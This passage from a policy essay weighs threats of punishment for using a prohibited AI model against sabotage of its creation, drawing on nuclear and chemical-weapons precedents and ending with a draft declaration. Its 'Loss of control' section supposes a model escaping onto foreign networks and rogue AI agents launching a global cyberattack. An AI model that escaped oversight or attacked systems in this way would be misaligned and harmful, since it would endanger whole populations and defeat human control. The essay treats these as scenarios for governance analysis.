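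States could threaten sabotage before a model is finished and punishment for its use afterwards. The threat of punishment would also discourage training, even though announcing it could suggest that a state may keep any model it manages to build. A state trains a prohibited model in order to use it, so training is worth less if the state expects to be punished for that use. Training would still need a separate penalty. Otherwise a state could build a model without penalty and store it until the deterring states lost interest.

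### MIRI's seven conditions

*Refining MAIM*, the MIRI essay criticising the sabotage proposal, lists seven conditions that successful deterrence should meet. The table compares the essay's assessment of MAIM with how well a threat against use would meet the same conditions.

| Condition | MAIM, as MIRI assesses it | Threat against use |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act is impossible without crossing the red line | Weak, because permitted automation is a short step from decisive advantage | Met for attacks, and met for secret research only if internal use counts |
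| Others can monitor the line | Weak, especially from abroad | Good for open attacks, poor for small secret runs |
| States can communicate the line clearly | Weak, because the proposal does not define it precisely | Easy for attacks, hard for research and advice |
| The threatening state is able to act | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays a project | Better, unless the model has disarmed the threatening state |
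| It is willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks | Strong after a destructive attack, weak after a harmless-looking use |
| The threat outweighs the gain | Doubtful if the possible gain is world dominance | Depends on the gain and on the odds of punishment |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, since leaders may be cautious or desperate | The same for governments, but not met by a model acting on its own |

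The main advantage of threatening use instead of creation is that a state is better able to carry out the threat. MIRI explains that sabotage would struggle to stop a project because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier checkpoint if someone damages it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In wargames that MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage commonly slowed both sides without halting either, although MIRI calls the sample limited. By contrast, a state can punish the use of a model without reaching the model itself, by cutting off trade, freezing assets or attacking something else that the possessor values.

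The drawback of a threat against use is that it relies on punishment from the start, which is a more dangerous kind of deterrence than denial. MIRI notes that analysts often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, provided it is credible. It worries that MAIM would shift from denial to punishment, because merely delaying a project would not deter a state that hoped to dominate the world.

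Hendrycks and Khoja answer the criticism about unclear lines by arguing that states can deter each other without precise ones. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The example supports a threat against use more directly than it supports MAIM, since rival states already have cyberweapons and the American warning is against using them. It is weak evidence for both, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack.

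MIRI accepts that its remedy, an earlier red line at chips and data centres, would delay some of the benefits of AI. Once a model is finished, limits on chips and data centres can only restrict how many copies whoever has it can run.

### How large the punishment must be

Whether a threat outweighs the gain depends on how likely the possessor is to be punished, and also on how likely it is to be punished even if it does nothing. Let *G* be what it gains from using the model and *C* the cost of punishment. Using the model leads to punishment only if the deterring states detect the use (probability *d*), attribute it correctly (*a*) and respond (*r*). If each figure assumes that the previous step succeeded, the probability of all three is

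*q* = *d* × *a* × *r*

There is also a probability *w* that the deterring states punish the possessor wrongly, for example because they blame it for someone else's attack. A possessor that refrains therefore expects a cost of *wC*. If it uses the model, it is punished with probability *q* for the use, and if that does not happen, it still faces the wrongful punishment. Its total probability of punishment is *q* + (1 − *q*)*w*. Use adds only the difference, which is

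*q* + (1 − *q*)*w* − *w* = *q*(1 − *w*)

The threat deters if the cost multiplied by this added probability exceeds the gain:

*C* × *q*(1 − *w*) > *G*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of detection is 0.8, attribution 0.6 and response 0.7, and the chance of wrongful punishment is 0.05. Then *q* is 0.336 and the added probability is about 0.32, so the harm from punishment must be about 3.1 times the possessor's gain. If only the chance of detection changes, falling to 0.1, the added probability is about 0.04 and the harm must be about 25 times the gain.

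The risk of punishing a possessor that has not used the model has little effect on deterrence when it is small. If the probability of such wrongful punishment is 0.5, however, the punishment in the first example would have to be about six times the gain instead of 3.1 times. If the probability is 1, no punishment is large enough, because the possessor will be punished whatever it does. A threat against use therefore cannot deter if possession will be punished equally severely in any case.

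The possessor is also more likely to be detected if it has to run the model for a long time. If each month of secret work carried an independent 0.1 chance of detection, the chance over a year would be about 0.72. A punishment of about 3.5 times the year's total gain would then be enough to deter it. A possessor that could get everything it wanted in a week would be much harder to deter.

The punishment anyone can inflict is also limited. If the worst available response would inflict a loss of 100 units on the possessor, threatening it can deter uses worth up to about 32 units under the first set of numbers, and only those worth up to 4 under the set with poor detection. A use that weakens the deterring states both increases the possessor's gain and makes a response less likely. With good detection but a response probability of 0.07 instead of 0.7, the punishment needed to deter a use rises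 to about 31 times the gain.

The inequality applies to a possessor that is indifferent to risk, which governments seldom are. MIRI notes that states are often risk-averse, so a smaller punishment might deter them. But leaders who believe that their country's survival depends on the model may gamble at odds that outsiders would consider terrible. The probabilities are also the possessor's own estimates, so even good surveillance does not deter a possessor that is unaware of it or thinks it can evade it.

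### Deterring conflict without restricting AI

Deterring states can also reduce what the possessor would gain from using the model. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States do this without trying to control the pace of AI. They see danger in an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making America's AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They say this is not a strategy for winning the race.

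Like a threat against use, their approach seeks to deter conflict and leaves the creation of models alone. It relies more on denial, because an attack on a well-protected country is likely to achieve less. Mazarr's similar plan combines promises of restraint, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, a society that can withstand attacks. He wants to preserve many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker could expect to get away with using superintelligence. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

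In the inequality, resilience lowers the gain from an attack and keeps the probability of a response from falling sharply. It also works against unidentifiable attackers, because nobody can exploit a flaw in a power station's software once it has been repaired. But protection takes time. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure can go years or decades without security updates, and that defences against an engineered pathogen would lag behind its release.

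The RAND proposals are also hard to reconcile with a ban on training. Mazarr insists that the United States must not fall decisively behind in AI, but states that obey a ban may have nothing as capable as the model whose use they want to deter. They would have to protect themselves with older models and conventional means, or relax the ban for defensive work and risk ending it.

### What draft agreements provide

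The proposed agreements concentrate on preventing the creation of such models. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have each party promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, defined operationally as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a party trains an AI above the permitted limits without authorisation, the others are to assume that it is trying to create superintelligence. But that assumption concerns the purpose of development, so a party caught with an illegally trained model could still argue that the model doesn't meet the definition and that running it is therefore not a prohibited deployment.

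Parties could keep using models trained before the agreement took effect, but could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training, a tenth of the limit for a new model. This rule accepts that the models exist but restricts what is done with them, roughly as a threat against use would for a prohibited model. Scher and colleagues do not think this is a good way to deal with a model that is already dangerous. They say the world must stop before such a model exists, because once one does, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls on inference would be more invasive. Barnett likewise thinks that if a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, the response should include at least monitoring the developer's inference and continued surveillance for attempts to smuggle out the weights.

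One precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, is closer to a ban on use. It forbids states from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and from transferring them to anyone. They note that it does not try to keep everyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They consider this too weak for superintelligence, which they want nobody to create even once. Once a model exists, however, a ban on using and transferring it may be the most that other states can get.

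A discovered violation might also break up the agreement. International law sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental, unforeseen change of circumstances. One likely trigger, according to Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Discovering a finished model would put more pressure on members to leave than discovering a rival's half-built data centre. A believable threat against using the model might give them a reason to stay, since they could protect themselves without building their own.

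Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply with such an agreement, unless the parties can shut down each other's AI infrastructure. But a state caught with a prohibited model has already lost much of its reputation for keeping this promise. To deter it from using the model, other states would have to go beyond disapproval and threaten something it still has to lose.

### Loss of control

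A possessor might also cause a disaster without intending to. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Armies and companies might come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous. Someone might release a capable agent without safeguards. Or automated research might outrun attempts to supervise it, which they consider highly likely if anyone starts a recursion at full speed. A possessor could cause any of these just by running its model, even for harmless purposes.

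Threatening to punish such a disaster would do little to prevent it. A government that runs a dangerous model presumably thinks it can control the model, so it does not expect to be punished. If it is wrong, it will be among the victims. Retaliation may then add little to what it has already suffered, and in the worst case nobody will be left to retaliate.

The threat can help only if it applies to running the model, whatever the outcome. A possessor might then run the model less often or on fewer chips, but the remaining risk could still be far too large. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of unrestricted use carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the threat cut both use and risk by nine tenths.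 The remaining 1 per cent would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

Fear of a rival could push a possessor to run the model despite the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a risk of ten per cent or more if the alternative was falling behind. A threat of punishment may increase that fear, especially if the possessor suspects that the deterring states are secretly building models of their own.

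The threat of punishment could also discourage a possessor from admitting that something had gone wrong. If its model escaped onto foreign networks, other states would need to know within hours which systems to disconnect. A government that expected sanctions or missiles might spend those hours trying to hide the escape. The deterring states could promise a lighter response to a possessor that reported quickly and helped to contain the damage. This promise would probably reduce its reason to be careful only slightly, since it would still bear much of the damage.

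Other states might also find it hard to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, playing senior American national security officials, had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was a key need in shaping the international response, according to the report. If the participants had blamed a state for an attack that no human had ordered, they might have started a war with a government whose help they needed.

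States that mainly fear loss of control would therefore need to stop the model from running or limit what it can access, by monitoring inference and restricting the possessor's chips. If the possessor refused, they would have to force it to accept inspectors or attack its data centres, which would bring back most of the risks that a threat against use was supposed to avoid.

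## What nuclear and chemical weapons show about declared threats against use

Governments already threaten to punish the use of weapons they failed to keep others from acquiring. The United States has told North Korea how it would respond to a nuclear attack. For most of the twentieth century, international law banned the use of poison gas in war but allowed states to make and store it. In both cases the threats were mostly public, so researchers can compare what governments said with what happened.

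### Choices in nuclear declaratory policy

A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when and how it would respond. Nuclear-armed states address theirs to adversaries, to allies who rely on their protection, and to states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons of their own. A statement that reassures one audience may worry another, which explains some of the odd wording in these policies.

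The United States is deliberately vague about what would trigger a nuclear response. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration said that the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, and that it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances" to defend the vital interests of the United States, its allies and its partners. It did not define these terms. It also kept open the option of a nuclear response to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, without listing them. *Nuclear Strategy and Policy*, a fact sheet the department published with the review, says the United States takes this approach because it "complicates adversary decision making".

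China's stated condition for using nuclear weapons is much clearer. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. It repeated the promise in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Other states cannot verify such a promise in advance, and American planners do not rely on it. The 2022 review predicted that China's growing arsenal would give its leaders new options, including limited nuclear first use.

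The doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024 lists the conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons. It may do so if an enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against it or its allies, or if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles or a massive air attack are on the way. It may also do so if an enemy disrupts the facilities it needs for nuclear retaliation, or attacks Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons in a way that critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity. Under the 2020 version, a conventional attack had to endanger the existence of the state. The newer text also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it. States that wanted to deter the use of a prohibited model might need a similar rule, since a possessor could lend the model to an ally and deny involvement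 in its use.

A vague trigger leaves an adversary unsure how far it can safely go, but it can also cause accidents. The U.S. Department of Defense warns that American forces might unknowingly cross another state's ambiguous threshold for nuclear use, and it recommends intelligence work and wargames to reduce that danger.

Whether vagueness deters better than a sharp line depends on how severe the punishment is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a possessor can use its model at any level from 0 to 80 and gains one unit per level. The deterring states might announce that they will punish any use above 50. Or they might say only that they will punish excessive use, so that the possessor thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80. Under the vague policy, a level of use *x* in that range leads to punishment with probability (*x* − 20)/60. If the punishment costs *C*,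 the possessor's expected net gain is

*x* − *C*(*x* − 20)/60

If *C* is 100, each extra level above 20 brings one unit of gain and about 1.67 units of expected punishment, so the possessor stops at 20. An announced limit would have let it go to 50. If *C* is only 45, each extra level adds just 0.75 units of expected punishment, so the possessor does best by going to 80. The announced limit then works better, because the possessor keeps 50 units by staying within it and only 35 by going to 80.

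The example assumes that the possessor is indifferent to risk and that the other states detect everything. Still, it suggests why nuclear powers can make vague threats, since even a small chance of nuclear war discourages most acts. States would probably punish secret research with a prohibited model much more mildly, for example by restricting trade, so they would need to define more precisely which acts they would punish.

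A declared threat can specify the response or leave it open. In its 2003 nuclear doctrine, India declared that its retaliation for a nuclear first strike would be massive. This may frighten an adversary more than an unspecified response, but if the first strike were small, an Indian government would have to either retaliate disproportionately or break its promise. Leaving the response open avoids this choice but lets the adversary hope that the response will be mild.

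No-first-use pledges limit what the state making the threat may do. The United States has repeatedly considered one, but President Obama's administration dropped the idea after Japan and other allies objected, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy* reports that Joe Biden, as vice president in January 2017, supported a related "sole purpose" policy, under which nuclear weapons would serve only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against it. As president he adopted neither policy. His administration concluded in its 2022 review that both carried an unacceptable risk, because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage and some allies were especially vulnerable to them. A government can also withdraw a pledge, as Russia did in 1993 when it abandoned the Soviet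 Union's 1982 promise of no first use.

Nuclear powers also make promises to states without nuclear weapons. The United States promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that complies with its non-proliferation obligations. This rewards restraint, as a threat against the use of a model would have to do. But a promise with the same condition would exclude a possessor that broke a training ban, which is the state that most needs reassurance. American policy towards Iran suggests an alternative. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* points out that Iran did not qualify for the general promise because it was in breach of its treaty obligations. Yet the review itself said that the United States would rely on non-nuclear superiority to deter Iranian aggression in its region as long as Iran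 had no nuclear weapon. States could likewise tell a known violator what they would refrain from doing as long as it did not use its model.

### The warning to North Korea

North Korea is the closest nuclear parallel to an actor that has a prohibited model, since other states tried to stop it from building a bomb, failed, and now try to contain it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the U.S. Department of Defense warned that any North Korean nuclear attack on the United States, its allies or its partners "will result in the end of that regime". It also said it would hold the regime responsible for passing nuclear weapons technology, material or expertise to anyone else. According to the Jakarta Post, the first Trump administration's 2018 review contained similar warnings.

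A week after the 2022 review came out, the American and South Korean defence ministers put the warning in the communique of their annual meeting for the first time. Jang reported in *SCM Joint Statement First Mentions 'End of Kim Jong-un Regime'* that they specified that it covered tactical weapons, meaning nuclear weapons designed for use on or near a battlefield. Otherwise, North Korea might have hoped that the warning would not apply to a small nuclear explosion over a military target.

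The best-known version of the warning dates from April 2023, when Biden and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, issued the Washington Declaration. Hayes, in *Dissecting the Washington Declaration*, lists Biden's threat to eliminate the regime as the first of the declaration's five key elements, but the threat is not in the text. In *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Biden and Yoon (2023) promised "a swift, overwhelming and decisive response" to a nuclear attack on South Korea, backed by the full range of American capabilities, including nuclear weapons. Biden made the threat at a press conference that day, where The Washington Times (2023) reported him as saying that such an attack would result in "the end of whatever regime" carried it out. The written text did not name that outcome, and neither it nor Biden specified how the United States would bring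 it about.

The two governments dropped the warning from their annual communique in 2025. Asia Economy's *SCM Statement to Drop "Maintain Current Level of US Forces Korea" Phrase* reported that November that they would leave out the sentence about the end of the regime, which had still been there in 2024. It linked the omission to efforts by South Korea's new government to ease tensions and keep talks possible. The published text, the U.S. Department of War's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025), omits the sentence but repeats the promise to defend South Korea with all American capabilities, including nuclear ones. A month later the White House published a National Security Strategy that does not mention North Korea. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) calls this a stark departure from the 2017 and 2022 versions.

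American officials did not stop warning North Korea altogether. The United States and South Korea also discuss nuclear planning in a consultative group. After the group met in June 2026, they restored a passage about the North Korean nuclear threat that they had left out the year before, according to Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance*. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US reaffirm goal of NK denuclearization* reports that the United States again promised to protect South Korea. *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the two countries' defence ministers have postponed their next annual meeting, so they will not issue another communique before 2027.

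American nuclear policy is also changing. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gave few details about nuclear policy, the Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* notes. In August, officials previewed a new review that will emphasise tactical weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading the review with the head of US Strategic Command, said he wanted "credible, rational nuclear options" in proportion to American interests in regional crises. The Pentagon had not finished the review by 24 November, when two Democratic senators asked for a classified briefing, Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports. The senators objected that leaders may consider low-yield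 weapons more usable, which would make a catastrophic nuclear war more likely, according to Kommersant's *Мал да опасен*.

The 2022 warning therefore remains in a document from a previous administration that no later review had replaced by late November 2026. North Korea could take the sentence's omission from the communique as an invitation to negotiate or as a sign of weaker resolve. According to Vesti.bg's *Вашингтон подготвя ограничени промени в ядрената си стратегия*, Colby told reporters in August 2026 that the American military was turning from regime-change operations to defensive deterrence. He was speaking generally, but North Korean officials may well have noticed. States that repeat a threat every year against using a prohibited model would face the same difficulty, because dropping one sentence would send a message whether they intended it or not.

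The threat against North Korean nuclear use has some practical advantages. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, North Korea's neighbours would have few other suspects, and the threat covers any nuclear attack, however small. It is harder to say how much the threat has achieved. North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon in war, but it may never have wanted to.

### The Geneva Protocol

The ban on poison gas is a closer precedent because it prohibited use but not possession. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states agreed not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. The protocol did not restrict developing, producing or storing these weapons, and it did not provide for inspections or penalties.

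France, the Soviet Union and Britain joined the Geneva Protocol on two conditions. The ban would bind them only towards other members, and it would no longer bind them towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies used gas first. For these states the protocol was in effect a mutual no-first-use pledge. It also gave them a reason to keep stocks of gas, since they could not threaten to retaliate in kind without it.

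This threat seems to have mattered more than the law did. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both were parties to the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides had large stocks of gas, and no army used it on a significant scale on the battlefield. Germany did use gas to murder prisoners in its extermination camps.

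In June 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use poison gas unless its enemies did so first. He warned the Axis powers that any use, including against American allies, would bring the "fullest possible retaliation" against munitions centres, seaports and other military targets throughout the country responsible. The United States had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so his statement did not depend on any treaty obligation. It combined a clear trigger, a specific kind of response and a promise of restraint.

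The United States prepared to carry out the threat. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari sank the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying about 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The Allies had secretly brought the bombs to Italy so they could retaliate if Germany used gas. The escaping mustard poisoned hundreds of people, including many Allied sailors.

Germany had the nerve agent tabun, which the Allies lacked. When Hitler asked about using nerve agents in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make them too. German leaders seem to have believed this, although it was wrong, and by then Allied bombers could reach most German cities. Fear of retaliation was probably an important reason for German restraint. Other reasons included the German army's dependence on horses, which are harder to protect from gas than soldiers are.

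Threats were less effective in China. In 1942 Roosevelt warned Japan that if it kept using gas there, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and retaliate in full. Japan continued, and the United States did not retaliate with gas. Gas use in China was harder for outsiders to verify than an attack on American troops would have been, and starting chemical warfare on behalf of an ally would have exposed American forces to gas attacks. States would face similar doubts if they threatened to punish a possessor for using its model against a distant country.

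If states deterred the use of prohibited models in the same way, each would have to keep a model of its own, which the training ban forbids. States that obeyed the ban would be in Ethiopia's position and have to rely on other kinds of retaliation. This is possible in principle, because the United States gave up chemical retaliation after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned possession as well as use since 1997. But the United States still has overwhelming conventional and nuclear forces. States without a comparable model could be less sure that their other weapons would be enough.

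### Iraq in the 1980s and in 1991

Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran show that a ban on use can fail when nobody enforces it. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983, and in 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. United Nations specialists found evidence of mustard gas and tabun in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the attacks but did not name Iraq until 1986. The United States condemned Iraq's use of chemical weapons in March 1984, then restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq that November.

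In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, killing as many as 5,000 people. The Security Council called on both Iran and Iraq to refrain from using chemical weapons. In August, six days after the Iran-Iraq war ended, it said it would consider appropriate measures if anyone used them in future. By then Iraq had used them for five years without serious punishment.

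Other governments knew that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. They did not want to punish Iraq because many of them, including the United States, feared an Iranian victory more than the chemical attacks. Governments might similarly tolerate a state that used a prohibited model against an unpopular enemy, especially if they benefited from the result.

Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait in 1991. On 9 January, a week before the bombing began, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva to deliver a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. Aziz read the letter but refused to accept it. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that it would hold Saddam directly responsible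 for terrorist attacks on coalition members. If Saddam ordered such acts, Bush warned, "you and your country will pay a terrible price".

Bush did not say what the punishment would be. In his memoirs, Baker says he deliberately left the impression that Iraqi use of chemical or biological weapons could bring a nuclear response. He also warned Aziz that the United States would then try to overthrow the regime. According to Baker, Bush had already decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons, even if Iraq used chemical weapons first.

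Some Iraqi officials later said the nuclear threat had worked. In 1995 Aziz told Rolf Ekéus, the head of the United Nations weapons inspectors, that fear of nuclear retaliation had held Iraq back. This is direct testimony from someone who received the threat, but he gave it years later and had reasons to shape it. Yielding to nuclear weapons would have been less embarrassing for Iraq than being unable to use its own weapons effectively.

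Saddam gave a different explanation when the FBI questioned him in 2004, saying that the weapons were for defending Iraq's sovereignty and that the 1991 war had not threatened it. Iraq's wartime orders fit this account fairly well. United Nations inspectors learned that Iraq had authorised commanders to launch missiles with chemical or biological warheads if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad, which suggests that Saddam was keeping these weapons as a last resort. Iraq also faced practical obstacles to using them, since coalition soldiers had protective equipment, coalition aircraft controlled the sky and the ground war lasted only about 100 hours.

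The burning of Kuwait's oil fields is further evidence that the letter alone did not deter Iraq from using chemical weapons. Bush had forbidden the destruction of oil fields in the same sentence as the use of chemical weapons, but Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti wells, and the United States ended the war with Saddam still in power. If the letter's wording had been decisive, Iraq should have respected both prohibitions. Iraq may have treated them differently because of what Baker said in person, or because its leaders believed the United States would never march on Baghdad over burning oil.

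The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Commitment Trap* (2000) that the nuclear hint was dangerous even if it helped. If such a threat fails, the president who made it may feel obliged to carry it out just to protect the country's reputation. Sagan preferred to deter chemical attacks with conventional threats, including the overthrow of the regime. His argument is a reason to threaten only responses that a government would actually choose, which excludes nuclear weapons for most uses of a prohibited model.

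The coalition's limited aim probably mattered too. Because it only wanted Iraq to leave Kuwait, Saddam could expect to survive if he held back his chemical weapons. The same threat would have had much less force if the coalition had been marching on Baghdad from the start, because he would already have been losing his hold on power. A state with a prohibited model would have equally little reason to leave it unused if other states were trying to overthrow its government.

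### The Syrian red line

In July 2012, during its civil war, Syria acknowledged that it had chemical weapons and said it would use them only against foreign aggression. On 20 August President Obama told reporters that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" and that crossing it would change his calculus.

The sentence was vague about both the trigger and the response. It was unclear how many weapons made "a whole bunch", and moving them to a safer place might have counted as a violation. The Syrian government could reasonably have concluded that a small attack would be tolerated. A changed "calculus" might have meant anything from new sanctions to an invasion.

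The Syrian government first tested Obama's red line with small attacks. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it expressed high confidence in that assessment and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by increasing support for the Syrian opposition, including military support, which the Syrian government found it could tolerate.

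On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's remark, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, while British intelligence counted at least 350. Videos of the victims spread within hours. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin in September, but they had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The United States blamed the Syrian government, but Russia disputed this.

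American forces prepared to strike, but the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 on 29 August against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he wanted to attack but would ask Congress first, and Congress soon looked likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

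Critics regard this as a failure to enforce a red line, because Syria killed hundreds of people with sarin and the United States did not strike. Defenders reply that the threat of an attack led Syria to give up more chemical weapons than bombing could have destroyed. Obama's threat failed to deter the use of chemical weapons, but it later helped compel Syria to surrender most of its known stock.

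Even that success was incomplete. Syrian forces dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, on opposition areas from 2014, and in April 2017 they used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the air base the attack had come from. A year later, after another chemical attack, the United States struck again, joined by Britain and France. Both responses were limited, and after the first, Syria's government evidently did not expect enough further punishment to deter it from another chemical attack.

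The possessor of a prohibited model could test a declared threat in the same way. But a surrender like that of Syria's chemical weapons would be harder to arrange, because the possessor could hand over the model and keep a copy.

### What separates gas from a model

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a rule of no gas is simple, while a rule allowing some gas raises questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. Because an army either uses gas or does not, two enemies can settle on a rule of no gas without negotiating. Obama gave up this advantage when he spoke of "a whole bunch of chemical weapons", which left unclear how much would cross the line.

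A ban on ever running a prohibited model would be as simple as the rule against using gas, but a state would give up much more by obeying it. Gas is useful for little except attack and the threat of attack, so a state loses few peaceful benefits by leaving it in storage. Never running the model would mean giving up the medical research, software and other benefits it could provide. Deterrence would therefore require either a heavier threat or permission for some uses, and each permitted use would make the rule less clear.

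Gas and nuclear explosions also leave physical evidence. Laboratories found traces of sarin in soil and victims' blood from Ghouta, and only a few states or groups could have made that much of it. A successful cyberattack is visible too, but running a model for research may leave no evidence in other countries, and if a copy were stolen, there could be many more suspects.

Iraqi and Syrian chemical weapons did not endanger the United States' ability to retaliate. Roosevelt's threat likewise relied on bombers that a German gas attack could not have eliminated. A prohibited model might remove the ability to retaliate, so the threat may have to apply from an earlier stage of use.

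### A sample declaration

A government that wanted to copy the nuclear and chemical examples might begin with two sentences:

*If any state uses a prohibited AI model against another state, we will impose severe consequences on it. We will not act against a state that merely possesses such a model.*

This sounds firm, but nearly every term leaves a loophole or needs a definition.

| Words | Problem | Possible repair |
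|---|---|---|
| If | Covers only completed acts, so preparations go unpunished | Start from the running of the model |
| any state | Leaves out companies, militias and allies that run the model for the possessor | Include anyone whom the possessor lets run it |
| uses | May or may not cover advice, internal research and training a successor | Forbid all running except closed tests |
| a prohibited AI model | Allows a renamed or retrained version to escape | Cover every model derived from it |
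| against | Requires proof of hostile intent and excuses accidents | Judge by the damage done |
| another state | Leaves out damage to foreign companies and international organisations | Cover damage outside the possessor's borders |
| we | Lets each member of a coalition wait for the others | Commit each member separately |
| will | Makes any failure to respond an obvious broken promise | Keep it, but promise only what members would do |
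| impose severe consequences | Could mean a diplomatic protest or a war | Name a minimum response |
| on it | Leaves open whether leaders or the whole population would suffer | Identify what the response would target |
| not act | Seems to cancel existing penalties for training the model | Promise only not to attack |
| merely possesses | Does not say whether copying, selling or retraining the model is allowed | Refer back to the permitted tests |

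The repairs lead to a less elegant version:

*If a state runs a model trained in breach of the agreement, or any model derived from it, except in closed tests on no more than sixteen H100 chips or their equivalent in total, or lets anyone else run it, each of us will stop supplying that state with AI chips and computing services, and will treat serious damage that the model causes abroad as if that state had caused it by force. We will not attack a state that keeps within these limits, although existing penalties for training or acquiring the model will remain.*

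The revised declaration sets a precise line for the milder punishment and a vaguer one for the more severe. A possessor knows that it will lose foreign supplies if it exceeds sixteen chips, the limit that the MIRI draft agreement sets for clusters outside monitored facilities. It does not know exactly how much damage would lead to war. This follows from the earlier calculation, in which a vague line worked only with a severe punishment.

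Some of the new words also create problems. "Derived" has to include a new model trained on the old one's outputs, which might share none of its weights. "Equivalent" will become harder to judge as chips and software improve. Engineers can still learn about flaws in foreign software from a "closed" test. "Lets" probably excuses a possessor whose carelessness allowed its model to be stolen. "Serious damage" might not cover stolen secrets or interference in an election.

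The minimum response would also have little effect on a state that makes its own chips or has already stockpiled enough. To deter such a state, the coalition would have to threaten something else the state needs. The promise of restraint is ambiguous too, because "attack" might or might not include covert sabotage of a data centre. A coalition that intended to continue sabotage would have to admit it or make a promise it did not mean to keep.

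The declaration would also have to survive changes of government. Members could attach its text to the agreement and require a vote to amend it, so that no single member could quietly leave out a sentence. But a member could still refuse to act on it, as Britain did when its parliament voted against military action in Syria.

### Existing declarations about AI

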